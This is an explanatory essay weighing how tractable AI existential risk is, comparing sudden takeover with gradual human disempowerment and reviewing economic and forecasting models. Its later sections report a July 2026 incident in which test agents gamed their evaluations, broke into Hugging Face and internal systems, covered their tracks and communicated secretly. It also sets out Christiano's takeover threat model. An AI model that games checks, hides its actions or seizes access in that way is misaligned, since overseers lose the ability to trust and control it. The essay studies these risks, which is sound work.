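# How Tractable Is AI Existential Risk? Sudden Takeover, Gradual Loss of Human Influence, and What Would Reduce Each

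## The question and the two kinds of catastrophe

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might end human control of the future, either by killing everyone or by leaving people alive with no real say over what happens. According to *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the three most cited living AI scientists signed a statement that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the public debate is about how likely such a catastrophe is. Tractability, or how solvable the problem is, is a separate question, because the likelihood of a disaster doesn't determine how much work it would take to prevent it.

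Whether AI existential risk is "more tractable than people assume" depends on what those people assume. Some expect extinction almost regardless of what anyone does, while others expect engineers and regulators to cope. The answer also depends on the kind of catastrophe, because a sudden AI takeover and a gradual loss of human influence may call for different remedies.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

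An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's power to shape its future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard definition, under which a risk is existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or drastically and permanently reduce its chances of developing in a good way. Extinction is one of his four classes of existential catastrophe. In another, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, and in a third, it reaches maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".

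Bostrom's definition covers any intelligent life that began on Earth, so one could argue that a flourishing civilisation of machines, with people pushed aside, would not be a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rules out this argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) by tying the definition to humanity, as most writing on AI risk does.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats disempowerment as existential only when it is permanent, meaning that humanity has lost both its influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. People could be alive and prosperous in that state. They would not have reached it if they had handed many decisions to machines but could still take them back. Tractability therefore depends partly on whether people can reverse a loss of influence, which would matter even if nobody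 could prevent the first losses.

### Sudden takeover

In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly seize decisive power against human wishes. The usual explanation starts with a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Kasirzadeh sets out two claims, both associated with Bostrom, that explain why misalignment could be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very capable system need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for very different goals. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would thus have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it did not hate them. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this argument depends on the system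 and its constraints, and does not show that every capable AI must seek power.

How suddenly the danger would arrive depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. MIRI expects a fast takeoff, and its researchers point to the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go is weak evidence for a fast takeoff, because a program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately who won, and few problems in science or politics allow that. MIRI's researchers also expect a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, and this argument does not depend on the comparison with Go.

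A press explainer, Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, gives a typical sketch. AI agents that can copy and improve themselves begin to pursue their own goals. They come to see killing people as a step towards those goals, and secretly spread a biological weapon before setting it off. The same article describes *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which superintelligent systems first marginalise people, then exterminate them by the mid-2030s. So even a well-known takeover story includes a period in which people are alive but have little influence.

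### Gradual disempowerment

People could also gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their central claim is that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay, think and fight, and that capable machines would remove that need.

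Tax revenue is one example of how this might happen. Firms replace staff with AI systems because the systems do the work better or more cheaply, and firms that refuse lose business to competitors. After some years, the government gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and little from taxing wages. Elections may continue, but the government then has much less reason to care what its citizens want. This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore discuss aligning whole institutions with human interests, as well as aligning individual AI systems.

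Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have ruined public debate, and attackers use household devices as entry points. Blackouts then bring down the financial markets, unrest follows, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that no government can stop.

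Decisive risk corresponds closely to sudden takeover. Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment overlap less than their names suggest. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario ends in a crash, with the power out, whereas disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it could happen while the economy grows and production becomes more efficient every year.

The obvious objection to the accumulative story is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. That connectedness explains how a local failure could spread everywhere but not why the damage would last, and Bostrom had already asked anyone who proposes a permanent collapse to explain why recovery would not occur. The disempowerment story has at least an outline of an explanation, which is that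 the people who would have to lead the recovery no longer have the resources to do it.

Writers use the phrase "loss of control" for both dangers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, surveyed existing definitions and found that some cover failures in present systems while others cover only superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, separates the two dangers. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It classes threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk, along with effects on jobs, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

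### Two opposite assumptions

Some people believe that alignment must succeed on the first try and is close to hopeless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Engineers normally learn by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky argues that they can't do this on the "first critical try" at alignment, because a failure could kill everyone. He also points out that researchers built neural networks around one mathematical function, the sigmoid, for decades before they found that a much simpler one worked far better. He expects the first dangerous system to rely on the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

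Yudkowsky grants that human science might solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. *The Problem* predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but it also says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. On this view, solving alignment in a hurry is hopeless, and preventing the catastrophe by not building the system is physically easy but politically very hard.

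Critics dispute Yudkowsky's confidence more than his concern. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, of the book Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president Nate Soares finds that the book's thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually win, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last is probably the most important for tractability, because weaker systems might provide the practice runs that Yudkowsky thinks are missing. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay replying to MIRI, accepts that takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's estimate that it is more than 98% likely.

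The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the opposite assumption, that ordinary engineering and regulation will cope. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and any effect on society. They argue that risks arise when somebody deploys a system, so companies, courts and governments get many chances to intervene along the way. They also think that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan's slide deck for the same project, *AI as Normal Technology*, says of the world's preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

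Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect profound change over decades, so they are not sceptics about AI as such. Their claim about control is the part most open to challenge. The Hindustan Times article reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, both say they have no reliable way yet to keep superintelligent systems aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that control does not require alignment, but then the controls have to hold. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction over the next decade at over 10%. That fits neither camp's view, because it is far too high for a problem that is on track but, as a lower bound, still leaves a lot of room for success.

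### What "slower and more diffuse" means

People who shift their concern from takeover to gradual disempowerment often say that the danger now looks slower and more diffuse. That description combines four things that can vary separately.

| | Typical takeover story | Typical disempowerment story |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of capabilities | A jump from human level to far beyond it | Steady gains, no jump needed |
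| Spread through society | Little needed before the seizure of power | Wide use in firms, states and private life |
| Where power lies | One system, or a group acting together | Many systems, companies and governments |
| Intent | The AI plans to gain control | Nobody plans the outcome |

AI capabilities can grow quickly while adoption stays slow. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects on society even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They report that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after the first release. Slow adoption is good protection against gradual disempowerment because people keep their jobs and their leverage as long as institutions don't replace them with AI.

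It protects much less against takeover, because a dangerous system may not need customers. The Hindustan Times article reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, took control of servers and tried to cover its tracks. The episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise at deployment and not in development, unless "deployment" includes a developer's own tests. However, it was far from a takeover, and people discovered it and responded.

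A gradual danger also requires more than modest AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, machines eventually outcompete people at almost everything, and influence passes to them gradually.

Whether an AI harm is intended is also a separate question from how many systems cause it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, scores AI dangers separately on whether anyone intends the harm and on whether it comes from a single agent or from the interaction of many. The Hugging Face attack involved many agents working towards a shared end. A single model can also do widespread damage without aiming to. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions all rely on the same model, they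 may all fail together. A forecast that power will be spread across many AI systems is therefore little help in predicting whether those systems will act against people, and a slow takeoff does not rule out a system that waits for a good opportunity to do so.

Yudkowsky's own argument suggests that slowness could make the problem easier. If alignment is deadly because there are too few chances to retry, a danger that unfolds over decades allows more of them. Legislators can amend a bad AI law, and a firm that has delegated too much can rehire.

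It could also make the problem harder. Engineers might in principle detect, retrain or switch off the system behind a takeover, but gradual disempowerment has no single fault to repair. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that human control may decrease so subtly that people lose authority before anyone notices.

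A piece of notation from Sienicki and Sienicki helps to show what is in dispute. They write the gap between AI and its overseers as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, as they admit. Still, the optimistic case for a slow transition looks mainly at the first term, which rises less steeply and lets the second catch up. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the second term, because the voters, officials and workers who make up much of the capacity for control are the same people whose influence is shrinking. Nobody has yet lived in an economy or a state that could do without human labour and thought, so history offers no direct test of which effect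 would win.

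## How tractability is measured

Since nobody can measure the gap between AI and its overseers directly, people who compare global problems usually ask something narrower: how much of a problem would a given increase in effort remove? GiveWell, which recommends charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, both judge problems by their scale, their solvability (another word for tractability) and their neglectedness. 80,000 Hours defines the three so that they multiply to the good that one extra dollar does:

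good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first bracket is scale, the second solvability and the third neglectedness. The percentages cancel, so the equation is true by definition and is not evidence about any particular problem. It is useful mainly because three separate guesses are easier to check than a single overall guess.

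80,000 Hours measures solvability as the percentage of the remaining problem that doubling resources would solve. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and doubling resources would remove 5% of it. The risk would then fall by one percentage point, to 19%. That reduction would cost another $200 million a year if the world now spends $200 million a year on the problem, but a hundred times as much if it already spends $20 billion, even though the solvability is the same.

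"Resources" here means only direct effort by people trying to solve the problem. This restriction matters more for gradual disempowerment than for takeover, because courts, unions and legislators may do much to preserve human influence without having heard of gradual disempowerment. Where others already do much of the work indirectly, doubling direct effort adds less, so 80,000 Hours would lower the solvability score.

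### Problems of unknown difficulty

A figure like that 5% is hard to come by, because nobody can say even roughly how much work the problem needs. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, and its companion essays, worked out how to reason in such cases. Cotton-Barratt begins with a simplification: every problem has a threshold, D, such that work short of D achieves nothing and work up to D solves the whole problem. Someone who has no idea whether D is a thousand hours or a billion should spread their belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 1,000 to 10,000 hours is as likely as 100 million to 1 billion. If x is the least work the problem could need and y is the most, the chance of success by the time people have done z hours is

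P = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Doubling z therefore adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to the probability of solving the problem, wherever in the range the doubling happens. If x is a thousand hours and y is a billion, y is a million times x, and each doubling adds 0.69/13.8, or about 5 percentage points. If y is only a thousand times x, each doubling adds about 10 percentage points.

These odds apply before anyone starts work. If people have done a million hours of work without success, they can rule out the lower half of the range, and the remaining half covers a factor of a thousand. The next doubling now has a 10% chance of success instead of 5%, but it also takes a million hours instead of a thousand, so each hour is about 500 times less likely to bring success.

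These figures assume that a solution exists somewhere in the range. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance of that should halve the first figure, to 2.5%. After a million hours of work without success, they should put the chance that a solution exists at one in three, and the chance of finding it in the next doubling at about 3.3%. Years of failure are therefore weaker evidence of intractability than they seem, at least for someone who expected the problem might be very hard.

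Cotton-Barratt intends the even spread for people who would assign no more than about 30% probability to any tenfold range of difficulty. People who know more about a problem's difficulty should use that knowledge. For example, doubling the world's budget for a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million in early 2020 would have achieved next to nothing, because making and delivering doses for everyone would obviously cost billions.

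A deadline also changes the calculation. Cotton-Barratt values research by how much sooner it brings a solution, and takes nuclear fusion as an example. With $5 billion of annual spending, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far, each dollar returns about $22. Fusion power would be worth having whenever it came, but a method of aligning superintelligence is worth nothing if it comes after a takeover, so only work done before then counts. If D could lie anywhere within a factor of a million, then adding 10% to the work the world would do by the deadline anyway raises the chance of success by ln 1.1 / ln 1,000,000, or 0.7 percentage points. People who believe that the world is on course to fall just short would need to know D almost exactly to be confident that a little more work would decide the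 outcome.

### How much tractability varies

Tractability can't differ all that much between problems because it depends on a logarithm. Cotton-Barratt expresses it as p / ln(y/z), where z is the effort so far and p is the probability of success by the time total effort reaches y. If p stays the same, raising y from ten times today's effort to a million times reduces tractability only by a factor of six. He concludes that this part of the estimate rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten or so.

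In a 2022 essay on the reading list of the EA Forum's *Tractability* page, Thomas Kwa argues that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be more or less solved after one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. So anyone who claims that AI risk is a thousand times less tractable than, say, pandemic prevention needs to explain which assumption fails.

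The argument for a hundredfold limit on differences in tractability assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, that the problem is solvable in principle, and that somebody has a plan for solving it. Physicists don't work on teleportation, however valuable it would be, because they wouldn't know where to start. Sudden takeover and gradual loss of human influence might both lack such a plan, if MIRI is right about alignment and Kulveit and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment. The limit would then not apply, and the first useful work would be to find a plan.

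Either danger may also consist of many problems, some easy and some very hard. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns to work on such a field are still roughly logarithmic if the difficulties span several orders of magnitude and harder problems don't have systematically larger or smaller benefits. About as many problems then need 100 to 1,000 hours as need 1,000 to 10,000, and each tenfold increase in effort solves one such group. This holds even if researchers can't tell in advance which problems are easy. It fails if one discovery is worth much more than all the others, which is close to Yudkowsky's view of alignment. In his view, a laboratory could solve ninety lesser problems and still lose everything on the first critical try.

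A different worry is that the outcome may already be more or less settled. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) models this by distinguishing a person's confidence in success from the underlying chance of success, p, which nobody knows. A unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success by a fixed amount, α, so the probability itself moves by αp(1 − p). That is largest when p is a half and close to nothing when p is near zero or one. Averaged over someone's uncertainty about p, the expected gain is

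α[p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)],

where p̄ is the average of p and Var(p) is its variance.

Two people might both say that humanity has a 50% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe. One thinks the outcome really is a toss-up, so for her the bracket equals 0.25. The other can't decide whether MIRI is right and the chance is 1%, or Narayanan and Kapoor are right and it is 99%. For him the bracket is about 0.01, so he should expect the same effort to achieve 25 times less.

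Forethought doesn't think real uncertainty about survival is so polarised. Near misses with nuclear weapons suggest that survival was never guaranteed, but it is also easy to imagine humanity surviving, for example by letting technology broadly stall at its current level. Forethought therefore estimates a smaller penalty for survival than the roughly 60% it estimates for reaching a very good future. The model's weak point is its assumption that α is the same whether the problem is easy or hard. A month of research might shift the odds much less if alignment is nearly impossible.

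### Tractability and total difficulty

Tractability is how much progress the next unit of work would make on a problem. It differs from total difficulty, which is how much work the whole problem needs, so a problem can be more difficult than another and still be more tractable.

Suppose A and B disagree about a risk. A thinks each extra person who works on it now does ten times as much good as B thinks, but also that a hundred extra people would be enough and any more would have nothing to do. B expects each extra person, up to perhaps a million, to be nearly as useful as the first. A rates the problem as more tractable, but B should want about ten thousand times as many extra people working on it, if the stakes are high enough to justify it.

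A and B answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other. A student choosing a career should care mostly about what the next person would achieve. She also has to allow for other people's plans, because if hundreds of others are about to take up the easy problem, they will probably solve it without her. A government deciding on the size of a research programme needs to know what the millionth person would achieve. Someone who learns that AI risk is "less tractable than people assume" may reasonably conclude that society should spend more on it.

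So a government deciding how much to do needs estimates of the risk at several levels of effort, not just a single solvability score. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made such estimates for takeover.

### What a society should spend

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, builds a simple version of such a curve. People choose how much to consume and how much to spend on safety, knowing that at the end of a period of about ten years there is a one-off chance that AI kills everyone. If each of N people spends x, that chance is

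δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Even unlimited spending removes only a share φ of it. The exponential term describes how the removable risk falls as spending rises, and α (a different quantity from Forethought's α) sets the rate. To make α easier to interpret, Jones restates it as ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

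In the baseline case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values a life at the $10 million that US agencies commonly use, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones defends spending so much to remove a third of a percentage point by pointing out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

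The optimum doesn't simply rise with the effectiveness of spending:

| Removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | Best annual spending, share of GDP | Removable risk eliminated at that spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2% | 15% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 87% |

The optimal amount to spend is lower both when spending does little to reduce risk, because people do better to keep more of their money, and when it does a lot, because they need less to remove most of the removable risk. The optimum falls quickly when spending is less effective. If a year's GDP would eliminate only 10% of the removable risk, Jones's approximation puts the optimum at zero. It is also zero if effectiveness stays at the baseline but the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

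Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is far bigger than present spending. That holds in most of his runs. But in the runs where optimal spending was zero, the risk is tiny or safety spending hardly works, so the recommendation depends on tractability and can't be used to establish it.

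Jones's curve and Cotton-Barratt's model also give very different values for the next doubling. Suppose a country spends 0.01% of its GDP on AI safety. On Jones's baseline curve, doubling that removes only about 0.035% of the total risk, compared with a 5% or 10% chance of solving everything in the examples above. By 80,000 Hours' measure, AI risk would be more than a hundred times less tractable on Jones's curve, but Jones, like B, still wants spending to increase, in his case by a factor of more than a thousand. The difference comes from the shape of the curves. Cotton-Barratt allows for the chance that a small effort finds an easy solution, whereas Jones assumes that each early dollar removes about the same small amount of risk. Neither shape comes from data on AI safety research.

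Another economic model gives a similarly large number, with less detail about what the money would do. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find that a planner acting for the whole of society would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid even a 1% risk. They compare a world that has the risk with one that gives up the consumption and is certainly safe, so their figure is the most that complete safety would be worth. A programme that removed only part of the risk would justify less.

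Both models are also about avoiding doom, and Jones values the loss from a catastrophe by the lives lost. By that measure, nothing would be lost in a future where everyone is alive and comfortable but has no say over anything. Anyone applying his method to gradual disempowerment would first have to assign a value to human influence.

### Where the measure breaks down

A charity that treats a disease one patient at a time can measure the percentage of the problem it has solved. This measure doesn't suit a mathematical proof, where 99 correct steps out of 100 may be worth very little. If alignment has to work completely the first time, it resembles the proof, and "5% solved" is best read as "a 5% better chance of solving it". Gradual disempowerment probably allows more partial success, since a country that loses its human newspapers but keeps its human judges has still kept some human influence.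 But if the loss becomes permanent past a certain point, work that only slows it may make no difference in the end.

Extra effort can also make things worse. In *Are AI risks tractable?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defun (2024) worried more about safety projects that do harm than about ones that achieve nothing, and gave research on training AI models with human feedback as a possible example. That technique makes models better behaved, but it also makes them more useful as products, which may speed up the race to build stronger ones. Cotton-Barratt's formula can't represent this harm, because its chance of success only rises with effort. The three-factor formula can, because it allows solvability to be negative. Suppose that half of a doubled budget removes 6% of the risk and the other half adds 4%. The net solvability is 2%, and dropping the harmful half would help much more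 than doubling the budget again. In reply to defun, the researcher Wei Dai suggested two kinds of work that he considers robustly positive, which are informing governments and the public about the risk and looking for important new arguments. Both suggestions are sensible, although neither would by itself make an AI system safe.

A more basic objection is that the reasons for thinking AI dangerous are also reasons for thinking the danger intractable. If a superintelligence can outwit every human and get past every security measure, research on those measures is wasted. If it can't, the problem may not be serious enough to need special effort. Critics who argue this way conclude that AI safety is worth funding only in the narrow range of cases where AI is powerful enough to be a threat but can still be contained.

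One can't estimate scale and solvability separately and then multiply the averages. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, AI is overwhelmingly powerful, the risk of takeover is 40%, and doubling the effort removes a thousandth of that risk. In the second, AI is manageable, the risk is 1%, and doubling the effort removes a tenth of it. The average risk is 20.5% and the average solvability is about 5%, so multiplying them gives a reduction of about one percentage point. But the expected reduction is 0.04 points in the first situation and 0.1 in the second, an average of 0.07, so the shortcut overstates the value of the work about fifteenfold.

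The window isn't necessarily narrow. Some safeguards don't have to work on a finished superintelligence, because people can apply them to the weaker systems that come first, while those can still be switched off or retrained. If no safeguard could ever work, people could still decline to build a superintelligence, as MIRI wants.

The same difficulty arises for gradual disempowerment, but from competition rather than superior intelligence. If competitive pressure to replace people with machines is strong enough to remove human influence from every institution, it may also be strong enough to defeat any law against replacing them. Anyone estimating both the danger and the effect of regulation therefore has to assume the same strength of competition for each.

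## Whether sudden takeover has become less likely

How much effort each danger deserves depends partly on how likely it is. The evidence up to the end of November 2026 does not show that a sudden takeover has become less likely. At the start of the year there were credible reasons to think it had, and at least one prominent researcher sharply cut his estimate of the risk, but later events weakened several of those reasons.

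### An early shift in expectations

Some researchers had begun to doubt the best-known takeover story by 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe a questionnaire that they sent in August of that year to 135 people working on AI safety or governance, at MIRI and similar organisations or independently. The 75 who replied had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

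- One AI system, hostile to humanity, quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems, which their developers have accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence (the researcher Paul Christiano described this gradual failure in 2019).
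- Advances in AI make a war between humans worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario, and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed a lot. The middle half of the answers about a single hostile system ran from 5% to 20%, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

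The clearest sign of a shift is that 69% of respondents had lowered the probability they gave to takeover by a single hostile system since their first year in the field. But they may not have thought takeover any less likely in absolute terms. Suppose someone puts the risk of a takeover at 10% and the risk of all other AI catastrophes at 10%. If she later raises the second figure to 30%, takeover falls from half of the total to a quarter, even though she considers it as likely as before. Clarke and colleagues suggest that respondents may have come to expect other scenarios to happen first.

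People can doubt that one machine will conquer the world and still expect AI systems to take control. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios involving misaligned AI. The survey has known faults. Its scenarios overlapped, and its definition of a catastrophe also covered a future in which people survive but make poor use of AI. It is most useful as a record of what safety specialists thought before ChatGPT existed.

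### Reasons for optimism in early 2026

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. A month earlier Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI systems under human control. He thinks current methods will be enough.

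Both were reacting partly to today's models. Dalrymple found them better aligned than he had expected, and he is hopeful about using weaker, trustworthy models to supervise stronger ones. Garriga-Alonso points to how developers train them. In the 2010s, many researchers expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone would teach such a system what people value. Language models learn first from vast amounts of human writing, so they understand human values fairly well before developers try to instil those values in them.

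A system can understand what people value and not act on it, as a con artist does. But Garriga-Alonso also doubts that any new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because building a model takes a great deal of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been extremely smooth so far. If he is right, developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, which Yudkowsky says they can't do.

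Other alignment researchers were less optimistic. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The evidence behind the optimism comes from systems that were too weak to take over, so it supports confidence in those systems more than in their successors.

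Dalrymple explained his view at greater length in *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), a 12 July episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He no longer thinks global coordination on safe AI is plausible. He thinks the crucial question is whether aligned AI systems can recognise shared notions of good, form defensive coalitions, and resist being corrupted by training that lets a model raise its score by fooling the program that checks its answers. Within weeks, the public learned of an incident in which that kind of training seems to have gone badly wrong.

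### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing new models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A swarm of 700 agents took part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

*Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (El Diario de Sonora, 2026) reports Christiano's account of what led up to the attack. The agents found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks, but that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. They went onto the open internet to learn more about how OpenAI was assessing them. In less than a week, they had in effect taken control of parts of OpenAI's internal system and were giving themselves high scores.

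This is fairly strong evidence for one part of the case for takeover, the instrumental convergence thesis. As the thesis predicts, the agents sought access and avoided detection to get a good mark in a test, a goal that had nothing to do with power. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems could defeat people who were trying to stop them, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and people discovered and contained the attack. Christiano himself says that this and similar events caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

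The incident seems to weaken only one of the two optimists' arguments. Garriga-Alonso's claim that developers can survive their failures and learn from them still stands, because OpenAI survived this one. Dalrymple relied on AI systems behaving well and hoped they would form coalitions to defend people, but here hundreds of agents acted together to attack a company and cheat in a test. The incident also looks more like the survey's scenario of several influence-seeking systems than its scenario of a single hostile machine, so people who had stopped worrying about the single machine had less reason to relax than they may have thought.

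The most sceptical reading of the incident came from two writers in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. They say they have no special expertise in AI but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones. They accept that the agents communicated secretly on message boards and covered up their cheating, but see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a poorly secured environment. They argue that every high-profile incident has involved models in training or under test, and compare this to test pilots pushing a prototype aircraft until something breaks. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

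Their account of the cause is nearly the same as Christiano's, since he too thinks that training rewarded cheating and taught the agents to hide it. They disagree with him about whether the same fault would be manageable in a much more capable system. Whether the agents have volition doesn't settle that, because an agent that has merely learned to break into computers for a better score still breaks into them. The point about commercial models is true, but a takeover could begin with a model that its developer has never released.

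The Breakthrough Journal essay also argues that people worry too much about extinction and too little about catastrophes that people could cause with AI. It cites a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, even though such a war might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. This is a good reason not to use extinction as the standard for AI safety in general, but a weaker reason to worry less about takeover, which could be existential even if nobody died.

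### Christiano's forecast

In November 2026, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a series of three talks he gave in Toronto, by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing goals are in charge on Earth, as humans are today, and that even the US president could not stop them. Christiano co-invented the technique of training models with human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he speaks only for himself.

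His best-known figure is 50%, and it applies only if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Some press coverage left out that condition. He doesn't expect people to develop AI in the very fastest way, so he hopes the real probability is much lower, but he thinks it remains "exceptionally high" with realistic policies. He says nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events from which to calculate such a number, so any figure is one person's opinion.

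Christiano extrapolates from the July incident to the much more capable AI systems of 2028, supposing they have the same fault. A system that has learned to protect its score by controlling the computers that award it would also gain from controlling the people who could intervene. It would benefit if their machines were compromised, or if fewer people were paying attention. It could take over a company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, with each step making the next easier. Christiano's host, Rob Wiblin, says the main differences in July were that the agents did not yet treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

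These are large omissions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees with Christiano but says the snowballing is the step many people probably don't believe. He lists several ways it might not happen: an AI system might get its high score and do nothing further with the computers, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage without unbearable harm. The events of July don't show how likely any of these is when the system is far more capable than its overseers.

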